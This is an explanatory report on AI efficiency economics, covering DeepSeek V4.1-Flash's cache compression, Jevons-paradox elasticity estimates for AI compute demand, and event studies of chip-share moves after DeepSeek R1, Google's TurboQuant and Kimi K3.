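DeepSeek has shown the method only on what it calls the smallest model of a new family. By the usual rule, training that model on 45 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion), not counting the later reinforcement learning. That is about 30 per cent more than V3 needed in 2024. Some of the models that Ho and colleagues studied in 2025 had already used more than 50 times as much compute. A larger model could share its cache in the same way and save the same proportion of memory, but nobody has shown publicly that it would keep its quality.

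The finished model also falls short of the frontier on hard tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, V4.1-Flash scored 90.6 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 89.1. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2 and Opus 5 scored 51.8. DeepSeek acknowledges that similar scores on easier benchmarks do not mean its model matches the leading closed ones.

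The fourfold saving applies to one component. If the long-range cache accounts for a share s of the cost of serving a customer, cutting it to a quarter reduces the total to

1 − s + s/4

With s at 30 per cent, the total falls by 22.5 per cent. Even with s at 80 per cent, it falls by 60 per cent, a 2.5-fold reduction. In addition, the arithmetic for reading is nearly halved, so agents that read a lot will benefit most.

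The larger model uses up some of the memory that the smaller cache frees. If each parameter takes one byte, V4.1-Flash's main network needs 268 gigabytes more than V4-Flash's. The cache saves about 2.7 gigabytes per million tokens, so a server must hold roughly 100 million tokens of active text before total memory use falls below V4-Flash's. A busy service can reach that level by serving many users from one copy of the model. A small company may not, and Helix found the model too large for the arrangement it had planned. V4.1-Flash also has a separate store of 196 billion parameters, which can be kept in cheaper memory outside the main chips.

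The design saves little in training, because training requires the model to predict every token and so to run both halves of the network.

### Known methods and room to grow

Most of the ideas come from earlier work. The two-part design builds on YOCO, a 2024 method where the upper layers of a model reuse the cache of the lower ones. Several research groups had shared caches or indexes between layers earlier in 2026, and the 4-bit format closely follows one from Nvidia. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine savings in the size of each entry, the number of entries per token and the number of layers that store them. Because these savings are counts of bytes, they multiply exactly, unlike most training improvements. Others have reproduced parts of the approach, but not yet the full combination.

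The cut also continues a trend at DeepSeek. The company calculates that V4.1-Flash needs 437 times less cache per token than its first language model, from late 2023. That averages almost ninefold a year, and at that rate a fourfold cut takes seven or eight months. V4.1-Flash came out sooner than that after V4-Flash, so it is somewhat ahead of the average. But DeepSeek's cache has always shrunk in large, irregular steps. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash used 7 per cent as much cache as V3.2, which is a 14-fold cut.

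The same methods have limited room left to shrink the cache. Four layers already supply the long-range cache for the whole model. If a future version stored only one entry per token, at two bits per number, the cache would shrink about another fivefold. Merging more tokens into each entry could save more but might lose details the model needs later. V4.1-Flash differs in this way from o1, whose method gave better results as developers used more compute.

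Using less memory could still speed up progress indirectly. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many attempts at each task, and every attempt needs its own cache. A smaller cache lets a developer run more or longer attempts on the same chips. DeepSeek found that results on very long tasks kept improving when it allowed up to a million tokens per attempt. However, it attributes essentially all of the gains from this later training to better tasks and data, and says it used no new training algorithm.

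V4.1-Flash is therefore most likely a level shift in the cost of reading and remembering long texts, and at most a small one in the cost of AI overall. Only later models could provide evidence of a slope change. DeepSeek plans a larger V4.1-Pro, which will show whether the compression still works at that size. If rivals adopt the method and their agents then pull further ahead of the old capability trend with each release, the case for a lasting change in slope will be much stronger.

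## Does cheaper AI reduce or increase demand for chips?

A method that halves the computing needed for each answer also halves the number of chips needed to give the same number of answers. But it also makes each answer cheaper, so people ask for more. Demand for chips rises if usage more than doubles and falls if usage grows by less than that.

### Jevons on coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons described this problem in *The Coal Question* in 1865. James Watt's steam engine did the same work as Thomas Newcomen's earlier design with much less coal, yet Britain's coal consumption rose sharply because cheaper power made steam worthwhile in many more industries. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if it raises total consumption. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox after DeepSeek's announcement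 in January 2025.

The paradox does not always hold. In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett pointed out that most studies of energy use today find that the rebound in demand is too weak to raise total consumption. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, but better fuel economy in cars mostly saves fuel. Farming is an even clearer case of weak rebound, because people did not eat much more as farms became far more productive, and the share of Americans who worked in farming fell from 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent in 2024. Some economists reply that efficiency also makes the whole economy grow faster, which raises energy use in ways that studies of a single market do not measure.

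### A rule for the size of the effect

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g, so that each answer needs 1/g as much compute, and the price also falls to 1/g of its old level. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers buy g^e times as many answers. Total compute is the number of answers multiplied by the compute for each one, so it changes by a factor of

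g^e × 1/g = g^(e−1)

If efficiency rises tenfold and the elasticity of demand is 1.1, customers buy 12.6 times as many answers. Each answer needs a tenth as much compute as before, so total compute rises by 26 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.7, customers buy only five times as many answers, and total compute falls by half.

| Elasticity | 2-fold gain | 4-fold gain | 10-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
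| 0.5 | −29% | −50% | −68% |
| 0.7 | −19% | −34% | −50% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | +7% | +15% | +26% |
| 1.5 | +41% | +100% | +216% |

The rule assumes that prices fall in proportion to the cost of compute. Suppose compute accounts for 60 cents of a $1 price, roughly Anthropic's position in 2025, and the seller still adds 40 cents after a tenfold efficiency gain. The price then falls only to 46 cents. With an elasticity of 1.1, usage rises 2.3-fold and total compute falls by about three-quarters. The elasticity would have to be about 3 to keep compute at its old level. If the seller keeps its margin at 40 per cent of the price, the price falls tenfold and the rule applies.

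A constant elasticity is also a strong assumption for a large change in price. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, a paper on cryptocurrency mining, give an example in which demand is a straight line:

Q = 1 + 3(1 − P)

Here P is the price and Q the quantity bought, and both start at 1. The elasticity there is 3, so by the rule any efficiency gain should greatly increase compute. But the elasticity shrinks as the price falls, because customers run out of uses for the product. On this line, a 1.5-fold gain raises total compute by 33 per cent, a threefold gain leaves it unchanged, and a tenfold gain cuts it by 63 per cent. Demand for chips can therefore rise after a small efficiency gain but fall after a very large one.

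The rule also holds everything else fixed, including the price of chips and what the models can do. If factories already sell every chip they can make, a moderate change in demand will affect chip prices and waiting times before it affects the number sold.

### Measured elasticities

Most published estimates for AI services use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models from different companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages. It compares companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices on the same day, because better models cost more and also attract more customers, which would distort a comparison between models. From 32,539 daily observations, it estimates an elasticity of 1.11. Without any adjustment for differences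 between models, the estimate is 0.55.

The main estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. The estimate also measures something narrower than the elasticity in the rule, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model, which adds nothing to total demand for chips. Suppose two hosts sell 100 tokens each and one cuts its price by 10 per cent. Its sales rise to 111, but 9 of the 11 extra tokens come from the other host. The first host's elasticity is 1.1, but across both hosts sales rise by 1 per cent while the average price falls by about 5 per cent, an elasticity of only 0.2.

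OpenRouter's software can also choose a cheaper host automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues concluded that their results go against the Jevons paradox in the short run. Their usage data also support this, because major model releases generally did not raise total OpenRouter usage noticeably above its existing trend. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

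Most models keep their launch price, so *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) had few price changes from which to measure how demand responds. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked each group's average price for 27 weeks, up to February 2026. The estimated elasticity was 0.78, but this depends on a guess about the size of the wider market. Assuming the market was 1.5 times OpenRouter's observed usage, instead of twice, raised the elasticity to 1.10.

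*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) covers a longer period, from February 2024 to May 2026. It compares the market shares of 261 model versions, controlling for capability, speed and other features, and finds an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version. That may be too low. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price and collect more revenue while serving fewer tokens, so a profit-seeking company should not stay at such a price. The paper's alternative method, which works backward from sellers' profit margins, gives values of about 1.4 to 1.9.

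Cloud computing, where customers rent general-purpose computers, is the older market most similar to AI. Hull and Sattath cite an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and more recent estimates from about 0.5 to 0.94. The next table shows what each figure would imply if it applied to the whole AI market and efficiency improved tenfold.

| Source | What the estimate is based on | Elasticity | Total compute |
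|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 1.11 | +29% |
| Lisk | Groups of one company's models | 0.78 or 1.10 | −40% or +26% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Market shares | 0.7 | −50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sellers' profit margins | 1.4 to 1.9 | 2.5 to 8 times as much |
| Hull and Sattath | Cloud computing in 2013 | 1.2 | +58% |
| Hull and Sattath | Recent cloud computing | 0.5 to 0.94 | −68% to −13% |

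Some lower figures deserve less weight. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. But it compared different models, and the popularity of expensive, capable ones hides much of the effect of price. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7 in its energy projections, but these are assumed rather than measured.

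OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that it handles about 2 per cent of the tokens that people and companies use worldwide. Its customers can change models much more easily than a large company with a negotiated contract can. Since the OpenRouter estimates also count switching between sellers, the short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably below 1. So in the first months after a sudden efficiency gain, serving customers would probably take less compute than it would have without the gain.

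### Why the long run may differ

Demand usually responds more strongly when customers have time to adjust. A company that has never used AI may need a year or more to decide on a use, build the software and change how its staff work. Even switching between models takes time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 12 per cent of buyers reconsider their choice in a given week. At that rate, only about 80 per cent of the response to a price change appears within 12 weeks.

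New uses can also appear that no earlier estimate could have included, such as agents. Borri and colleagues count a request as agentic if the model calls an outside tool. Such requests accounted for almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 but about half by April 2026.

Customers also spend their savings on better models. Zhang and colleagues measured that the price of a fixed level of quality fell by 71 per cent a year, but the average price customers paid per token fell by only 17 per cent. A customer who switches to a larger model uses more chips for the same number of tokens, and an elasticity measured in tokens does not include that increase.

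*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models' demand for computing has no natural limit, because developers and users will use any efficiency gain for longer chains of reasoning as long as more computing gives better answers. This is plausible for hard problems in science or programming, where a better answer can be worth a great deal, but less so for routine work. Demirer and colleagues found that people who used AI for translation and trivia mostly chose models well below the frontier, although better ones were available.

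The long-run elasticity can't be measured from growth in usage alone. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. The price of a given quality fell 71 per cent a year, or about 27-fold over the same period. If the lower price had caused all of the growth, the elasticity would be about 2.9, and compute use would have risen sharply even with enormous efficiency gains. But models also became much more capable, and OpenRouter attracted new customers. The long-run elasticity may well be above 1, but no study has separated the effect of price from these other causes.

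### Barnett's argument for higher spending

Barnett argued in his Epoch AI essay that algorithmic progress was likely to increase spending on AI compute, even as a share of the economy, for two reasons. The first, which he called the performance effect, is that a better method makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. The second, the substitution effect, comes from using AI in place of other things companies buy, above all employees' work. If AI can do that work, then as it gets cheaper, companies will move money from those budgets to AI.

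The performance effect matters because the elasticities above cover only customers' use, which is just part of the demand for chips and less than a third in Anthropic's case. Suppose a company uses a third of its compute for customers, whose elasticity is 0.7, and spends a fixed budget on research and training. After a tenfold efficiency gain, compute for customers falls by half, but the company's total falls by only about 17 per cent. If the company responds to the better methods by raising its research and training budget by a quarter, its total stays the same.

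Only some efficiency methods raise the highest level of performance developers can reach. Barnett noted that distillation mostly lets more developers reach an existing level, while several of DeepSeek's methods, including its compressed KV cache and its way of balancing work among experts, should also help the largest models.

His historical evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms improved rapidly. This refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase, because excitement about AI could have increased funding for both researchers and chips.

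Barnett also gives the best counterexample to his own view. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000. The share then fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6 per cent when Barnett wrote, so extending the trend in 2000 would have produced a wrong forecast. He attributes the decline to saturation. A second mobile phone, for example, adds little because a person can use only one at a time.

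AI could follow the same path if its abilities stopped at roughly the level of early 2025 chatbots. Most people would eventually have a chatbot, and a method that halved the compute it needed would mainly reduce the number of chips. Barnett expected AI to go much further and automate many kinds of work. American workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP, so if businesses spent as much on compute as they now spend on wages, computing's share of the economy would rise 100-fold. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because competition between AI companies could push the price of automated work far below the wages it replaces. Total spending would then depend on how much extra work businesses wanted.

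Since Barnett wrote, agents have opened up a large new use for AI beyond conversation, which supports his view. But computing also gained new uses for forty years before its share of the economy began to fall.

### Capital spending since January 2025

Large technology companies have spent much more since DeepSeek's announcement. Zhang and colleagues report that the four largest American cloud companies planned capital expenditure of about $325 billion for 2025. They actually spent about $410 billion that year, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

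| Combined capital spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2025, planned | $325 billion |
| 2025, actual | $410 billion |
| 2026, forecasts made in 2025 | Over $500 billion |
| 2026, plans as of October 2026 | Up to $740 billion |

These sums also pay for buildings, power equipment and some projects unrelated to AI, so they are only a rough measure of spending on AI chips. Still, the increase is far too large to fit the prediction that cheaper AI would soon lead these companies to cut back.

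It is much weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase. The 2026 plans are about 80 per cent above actual spending in 2025, which is consistent with efficiency having either raised or lowered spending. Without the efficiency gains, spending might have doubled, in which case the gains held it down, or it might have grown by only half, in which case cheaper AI added the rest. Companies also had other reasons to spend more. Their models were improving, their rivals were building, and data centres take so long to plan and build that part of each year's spending follows from earlier decisions.

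To separate these causes, a researcher would need prices that changed for a reason unrelated to demand. Zhang and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek's release caused such a change by forcing rivals to cut their prices, but the listed prices of other models barely moved. When the researchers applied the same calculation to all 26 eight-week periods in their data, the result for the weeks around the release fell in the middle of the range. Economists can therefore learn almost nothing about how demand responds to price from the best-known efficiency announcement.

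### A saving in one component

The elasticity rule treats compute as a single product, but a method may save only one part of it. For example, the fourfold cut in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's KV cache lowers the cost of an answer by 22.5 per cent if the cache accounted for 30 per cent of that cost. If the price falls in proportion and usage rises, demand for the other components rises by the same percentage as usage, because each answer still needs as much of them as before. Each answer needs only a quarter as much cache memory, so demand for that memory falls unless usage at least quadruples.

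| Elasticity | Usage and other components | Cache memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +20% | −70% |
| 1.1 | +32% | −67% |
| 2.0 | +66% | −58% |

Usage would have to quadruple to keep demand for cache memory at its old level. The price falls by less than a quarter, so quadrupling usage would take an elasticity of about 5.4, well above any of the estimates for AI services. So a method can increase demand for processors while sharply reducing demand for the component it uses less of.

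The calculation assumes that conversations stay the same length. If developers use the memory savings to let their agents keep four times as much text, the cache returns to its old size. This is realistic because agents do better on long tasks when they can keep more text.

Companies can't immediately respond to a memory saving by buying less memory per processor, because AI chips come with a fixed amount. They can run more conversations on each chip. If memory was limiting the number of conversations, the company needs fewer chips for the same work, which reduces demand for processors as well as memory. If the processor was already the limit, the freed memory goes unused until customers submit longer texts or chipmakers design chips with less memory.

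## How have markets reacted to efficiency news since 2025?

Two efficiency announcements since January 2025 have coincided with clear falls in the shares of chipmakers they might have hurt: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and TurboQuant, a Google method for shrinking the KV cache, in March 2026. Commentators also blamed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for falls in July 2026, but chip shares had already been dropping for weeks, and K3 was not especially cheap. Other releases with similar or larger claimed savings moved share prices much less.

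In the table, "index" means the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies traded in the United States.

| Date | Claim | First move in chip shares | Later | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3: final training run for $5.576 million | None comparable to January's | Nvidia fell 17% a month later | Year-end holidays |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1: reasoning close to OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price | Nvidia −17% and index −9.1% on 27 January | Index fell at least 10% in one week of April 2025 | Company results |
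| 28 April 2025 | TurboQuant paper: KV cache more than 5 times smaller | None comparable to March 2026 | Micron shares more than quadrupled in the year to March 2026 | Recovery from April's slump |
| 24 March 2026 | Google's post on TurboQuant: KV cache at least 6 times smaller | Micron −3.5% on 25 March and −7.2% during trading on 26 March | Micron at a record on 15 June | Micron already falling since its results |
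| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4: near-frontier performance at very low prices | Milder than after R1 | Index at a record on 22 June | Index down 5% during trading on 28 April |
| Mid-June 2026 | GLM-5.2: strong open-weight model at low prices | No lasting fall | Index at a record on 22 June | Long rally in chip shares |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3: close to the best American models for less money | Index −4.3% on 16 July and about −1.6% on 17 July | Index down a further 5% during trading on 28 July | Chipmaker TSMC's spending plans, delay to Google's Gemini, interest rates, war with Iran |

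### How an event study works

A share can fall on the day of an announcement for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Economists try to separate the two with an event study:

1. Find the first moment at which investors could have known the news.
2. Choose a window around it, usually one to several trading days. A short window lets in less unrelated news but can miss a slow reaction.
3. Use an earlier period, often several months, to measure how the share usually moves with the whole market.
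4. Subtract the return that this relation predicts from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
5. Compare the abnormal return with the share's usual unexplained ups and downs.
6. Check what else happened during the window.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a short formula:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return and M is the market's. β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by one per cent, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat.

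*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study from Italy's central bank, reports that Nvidia fell 17.0 per cent between the close on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 1.5 per cent. Suppose that Nvidia's β is 2 and its α is zero. Nvidia would then be expected to fall 3 per cent, so its abnormal return is −14 per cent. If Nvidia's unexplained daily moves are typically about 3 per cent, Monday's was nearly five times as large as usual. The values for β and the typical move are assumptions, but even with a β of 3, the abnormal return is −12.5 per cent.

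Subtracting the overall market move can remove too much when the affected companies make up much of the market. By July 2026, chip shares accounted for more than 20 per cent of the S&P 500, up from 8 per cent three or four years earlier, according to a strategist interviewed for 金融界's *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), a Chinese market report. At that weight, a 6 per cent fall in chip shares lowers the index by about 1.2 per cent on its own. An event study would count that as a general market fall and subtract it, removing part of the effect it is trying to measure.

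### DeepSeek R1 and a month-old number

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but chip shares did not fall sharply until a week later. DeepSeek had published the widely reported $5.576 million cost figure even earlier, in its V3 report on 27 December 2024. If investors acted on all public information immediately, that figure should have moved prices in December.

Taboga, drawing on market commentary, suggests that investors reacted only after figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. Most investors may not have noticed V3, or they may have seen no reason to care about a cheap chatbot until R1 showed that DeepSeek could build a rival to o1 on top of it. An event study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its result depends heavily on the date it uses. A two-day window starting on 20 January would have missed the largest one-day loss of market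 value that any company had ever suffered, about $590 billion.

Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported that shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all tumbled that Monday, but in Taboga's closing prices Amazon rose 0.2 per cent and Meta rose 1.9 per cent. Both companies buy AI chips in enormous numbers. Cheaper AI should help buyers of chips and may hurt sellers, so Meta's gain on a day when Nvidia lost a sixth of its value looks like a reaction to news about chip demand. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since Alphabet and Microsoft are also large buyers and their shares fell 4.2 and 2.1 per cent.

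Within a day, many analysts thought investors had overreacted. The investment bank Jefferies called R1 part of "an ongoing evolution, not revolution". But chip shares did not climb steadily from there. In April 2025, amid a wider slump over American tariffs, the semiconductor index had a week at least as bad as its 10 per cent fall in mid-July 2026. Share prices three months after R1 are therefore a poor measure of its effect, because they mostly reflect the tariffs.

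### TurboQuant, eleven months late

TurboQuant shrinks the KV cache by storing its numbers less precisely. It first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers, which spreads the information evenly enough that rounding each number separately does little damage. It then uses one extra bit per number to correct a bias that the rounding introduces. Google's researchers described the method in a blog post on 24 March 2026. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026) reported that the method made the cache at least six times smaller with no loss of accuracy in tests on fairly small open-weight models.

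The next day, Micron, an American maker of memory chips, was down 3.46 per cent and SanDisk, which makes flash memory, was down 3.17 per cent, according to Benzinga's *Memory Stocks Slide As Google's New AI Efficiency Breakthrough* (2026). The falls were larger on 26 March, when Micron lost 7.2 per cent, SanDisk 10.1 per cent and Seagate 8.3 per cent during American trading, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*. In Seoul, SK Hynix closed more than 6 per cent lower and Samsung 4.7 per cent lower. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, fell almost 6 per cent, according to Quartz.

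Yet the method had been public for almost eleven months. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues posted *TurboQuant* on the preprint server arXiv on 28 April 2025, and its introduction already reported shrinking the cache more than fivefold. The paper found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5 bits. Compared with the usual 16 bits, those are reductions of about 4.6-fold and 6.4-fold, so the paper contained nearly everything in the 2026 headline. While it was public, investors bid up memory shares. By late March 2026, Samsung's had risen by almost 200 per cent in a year, and Micron's and SK Hynix's by more than 300 per cent.

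The fall in March was therefore mostly a reaction to publicity. The blog post did add that Google thought the method important and that a leading conference had accepted the paper. But it did not announce that Google had deployed the method, and Quartz noted that TurboQuant was still a laboratory development without wide use. Strictly, an event study of the information should start on 28 April 2025, because one that starts on 24 March 2026 measures the effect of many investors hearing about it at the same time.

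Even that would be hard to measure, because memory shares were already falling before Google's post. Micron had published excellent results on 18 March, but its shares were falling for a fifth day when the reaction to TurboQuant was first reported, according to Stocktwits' *MU Stock Selloff Intensifies After Google’s TurboQuant Rollout, Debt Buyback* (2026). Micron was also buying back debt that week. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, thought shareholders had been looking for a reason to sell after a long rally. He described TurboQuant itself as "evolutionary, not revolutionary".

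The shares that investors sold also fit the technical news poorly. A model keeps the cache it is using in fast memory close to the processor, and Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung make that memory. Seagate makes hard disks, which are far too slow for that job, but its shares fell further than Micron's. By 27 March, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had steadied while those of flash-memory makers kept falling, according to Wallstreetcn's *After two consecutive days of sharp declines* (2026). Morgan Stanley analysts explained this by arguing that the method threatened flash memory more than fast memory. Another explanation is that investors were selling any shares that had risen a lot and were labelled "memory" or "storage".

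By the end of March, Micron's shares had fallen about 30 per cent since its results that month, according to Malik's *MU, SNDK, WDC, STX* (2026). They needed to rise about 43 per cent to recover, and did so in less than three months. On 15 June, Micron, SanDisk, Seagate and Western Digital all reached record prices, according to a headline accompanying 第一财经's Chinese market bulletin *费城半导体指数大跌5%* (2026).

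### A bear market that began before Kimi K3

The semiconductor index rose more than 80 per cent in the first half of 2026 and peaked on 22 June. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* that it then fell 6.3 per cent on 1 July and 5.4 per cent on 2 July, which compounds to 11.4 per cent. These falls came two weeks before K3 appeared. Investors were moving money from chipmakers to software companies, and the Dow Jones index of large American companies closed at a record on the second day.

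The index fell again on 16 July, by 4.29 per cent, after TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, published its results. TSMC's profit had risen 77 per cent, but it raised its planned investment for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and investors doubted that spending on AI could continue at such a pace. This worry is different from the fear that efficiency will reduce demand for chips. TSMC invests more when it expects to sell more chips, so its new plan signalled stronger demand.

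By the end of that week the index was in a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20 per cent from a recent peak. Accounts differ on whether it crossed that line on 16 or 17 July. Its 10 per cent fall that week was the largest since April 2025, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：三大指数集体收跌 费城半导体指数进入熊市* (2026), a Chinese report on that Friday's close. Even so, a 22 per cent fall after an 80 per cent rise would leave the index about 40 per cent higher than at the start of the year.

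The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index kept falling. It was down 5 per cent in early trading on 28 July, according to 金融界's *美股AI硬件个股继续回调 费城半导体指数下跌5%* (2026), and down about 3 per cent during trading the next day.

Falls of this size were so common that one could easily coincide with a model release by chance. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至3.10%* (2026), a Chinese newspaper bulletin, links to earlier reports of falls of 5 per cent or more during trading on 28 April, 13 May, 5 June and 26 June. With 1, 2, 17 and 28 July, that makes at least eight such days in about 63 trading days. Of the 62 pairs of consecutive trading days in that period, 13 include at least one of the eight. If a model had been released on a random day, there would therefore have been about a one-in-five chance of the index falling 5 per cent or more that day or the next, even if the release had no effect on the market.

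### What happened when Kimi K3 appeared

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models ever. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for designing web pages. It also warned that K3 had been available for only hours and was "not the bargain Chinese models are typically known for".

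Taboga calculated that the semiconductor index fell 5.8 per cent from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July. The 4.29 per cent fall on 16 July accounts for most of it:

(1 − 0.058) ÷ (1 − 0.0429) = 0.984

The index fell only about 1.6 per cent on 17 July, the first full day American investors could react to K3. Moonshot announced K3 at some point on 16 July, so some investors may have sold that day after hearing the news. But Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) gives other reasons for the falls on 16 July. Alphabet lost nearly 4.5 per cent after reports that Google had delayed its next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and weak retail sales also hurt investor sentiment.

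The date of K3's unveiling is also uncertain. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) gives it as Friday 17 July instead of Thursday, perhaps because of the time difference with Beijing or because Moonshot exhibited the model at a Shanghai conference that day. An event study that used Friday would attribute at most 1.6 per cent of the index's fall to K3, compared with 5.8 per cent in Taboga's window.

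Early headlines on 17 July reported much larger losses than remained at the close. Within 15 minutes of the opening, the semiconductor index was down 5 per cent and Nvidia was down more than 4 per cent. Buyers then returned. Nvidia finished 2.21 per cent lower, and the index closed down about a third as much as at its low point that day. Many memory and storage shares, which had fallen hardest the day before, ended the day higher. Seagate gained 5.7 per cent and SK Hynix's American shares 1.1 per cent.

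Asian shares reacted more strongly. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reported that TSMC fell 7 per cent, the Japanese investment company SoftBank 9 per cent and the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, almost 30 per cent. But Friday was also the first full trading day after TSMC announced its spending plans, so its fall reflects at least two pieces of news. Gordon acknowledges that chip shares were already selling off. *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (ABC News, 2026), published the same afternoon, attributed the falls to TSMC's plans, profit-taking after a long rise and fears of higher interest rates, and did not mention K3.

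The fall in Zhipu's shares is the strongest evidence that K3 affected share prices. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), investors had considered Zhipu China's best open-weight developer until K3 appeared, and its shares lost almost 40 per cent over two trading days. General worries about chip spending or interest rates could hardly explain such a large fall in one AI developer.

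### Taboga's comparison of R1 and K3

Taboga asks why two releases that seemed so alike affected different companies. The table gives the main returns from the study.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (large technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
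| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not available | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount both times. In January 2025, companies that supply computing lost the most, and in July 2026, Chinese developers that compete with Moonshot did. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs and K3 as news that one more company could make a frontier model. Shares in Chinese companies with large businesses outside AI models, such as Alibaba and Tencent, hardly fell when K3 appeared, although these companies also publish good open-weight models. Taboga argues that they were safer because they can already earn money from AI through their customers, data centres and other products, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax depend mainly on their models.

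The cost comparison supports this reading. R1's price per token was about one twenty-seventh of o1's. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But K3 generated about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same set of tests, so Taboga compared the total cost of running those tests.

| Model | Cost of the full set of tests |
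|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 |

K3 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 and cost 35 per cent less, a 1.5-fold saving. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as in Roodman's study, ordinary progress would produce the same saving in two months. K3 was also the slowest of the six models. Taboga concludes that K3 came with no claim of low cost comparable to R1's, although several news reports described it as matching the best American models "at a fraction of the cost". On these figures, K3 barely qualifies as an efficiency announcement.

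Taboga does not present the returns as effects of the two models. They are raw price changes, not adjusted for the wider market as they would be in a full event study, and both windows fall in earnings season. The K3 window also includes the wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the releases' effects may even have been larger than the losses, because good news on the same days may have offset some of the damage.

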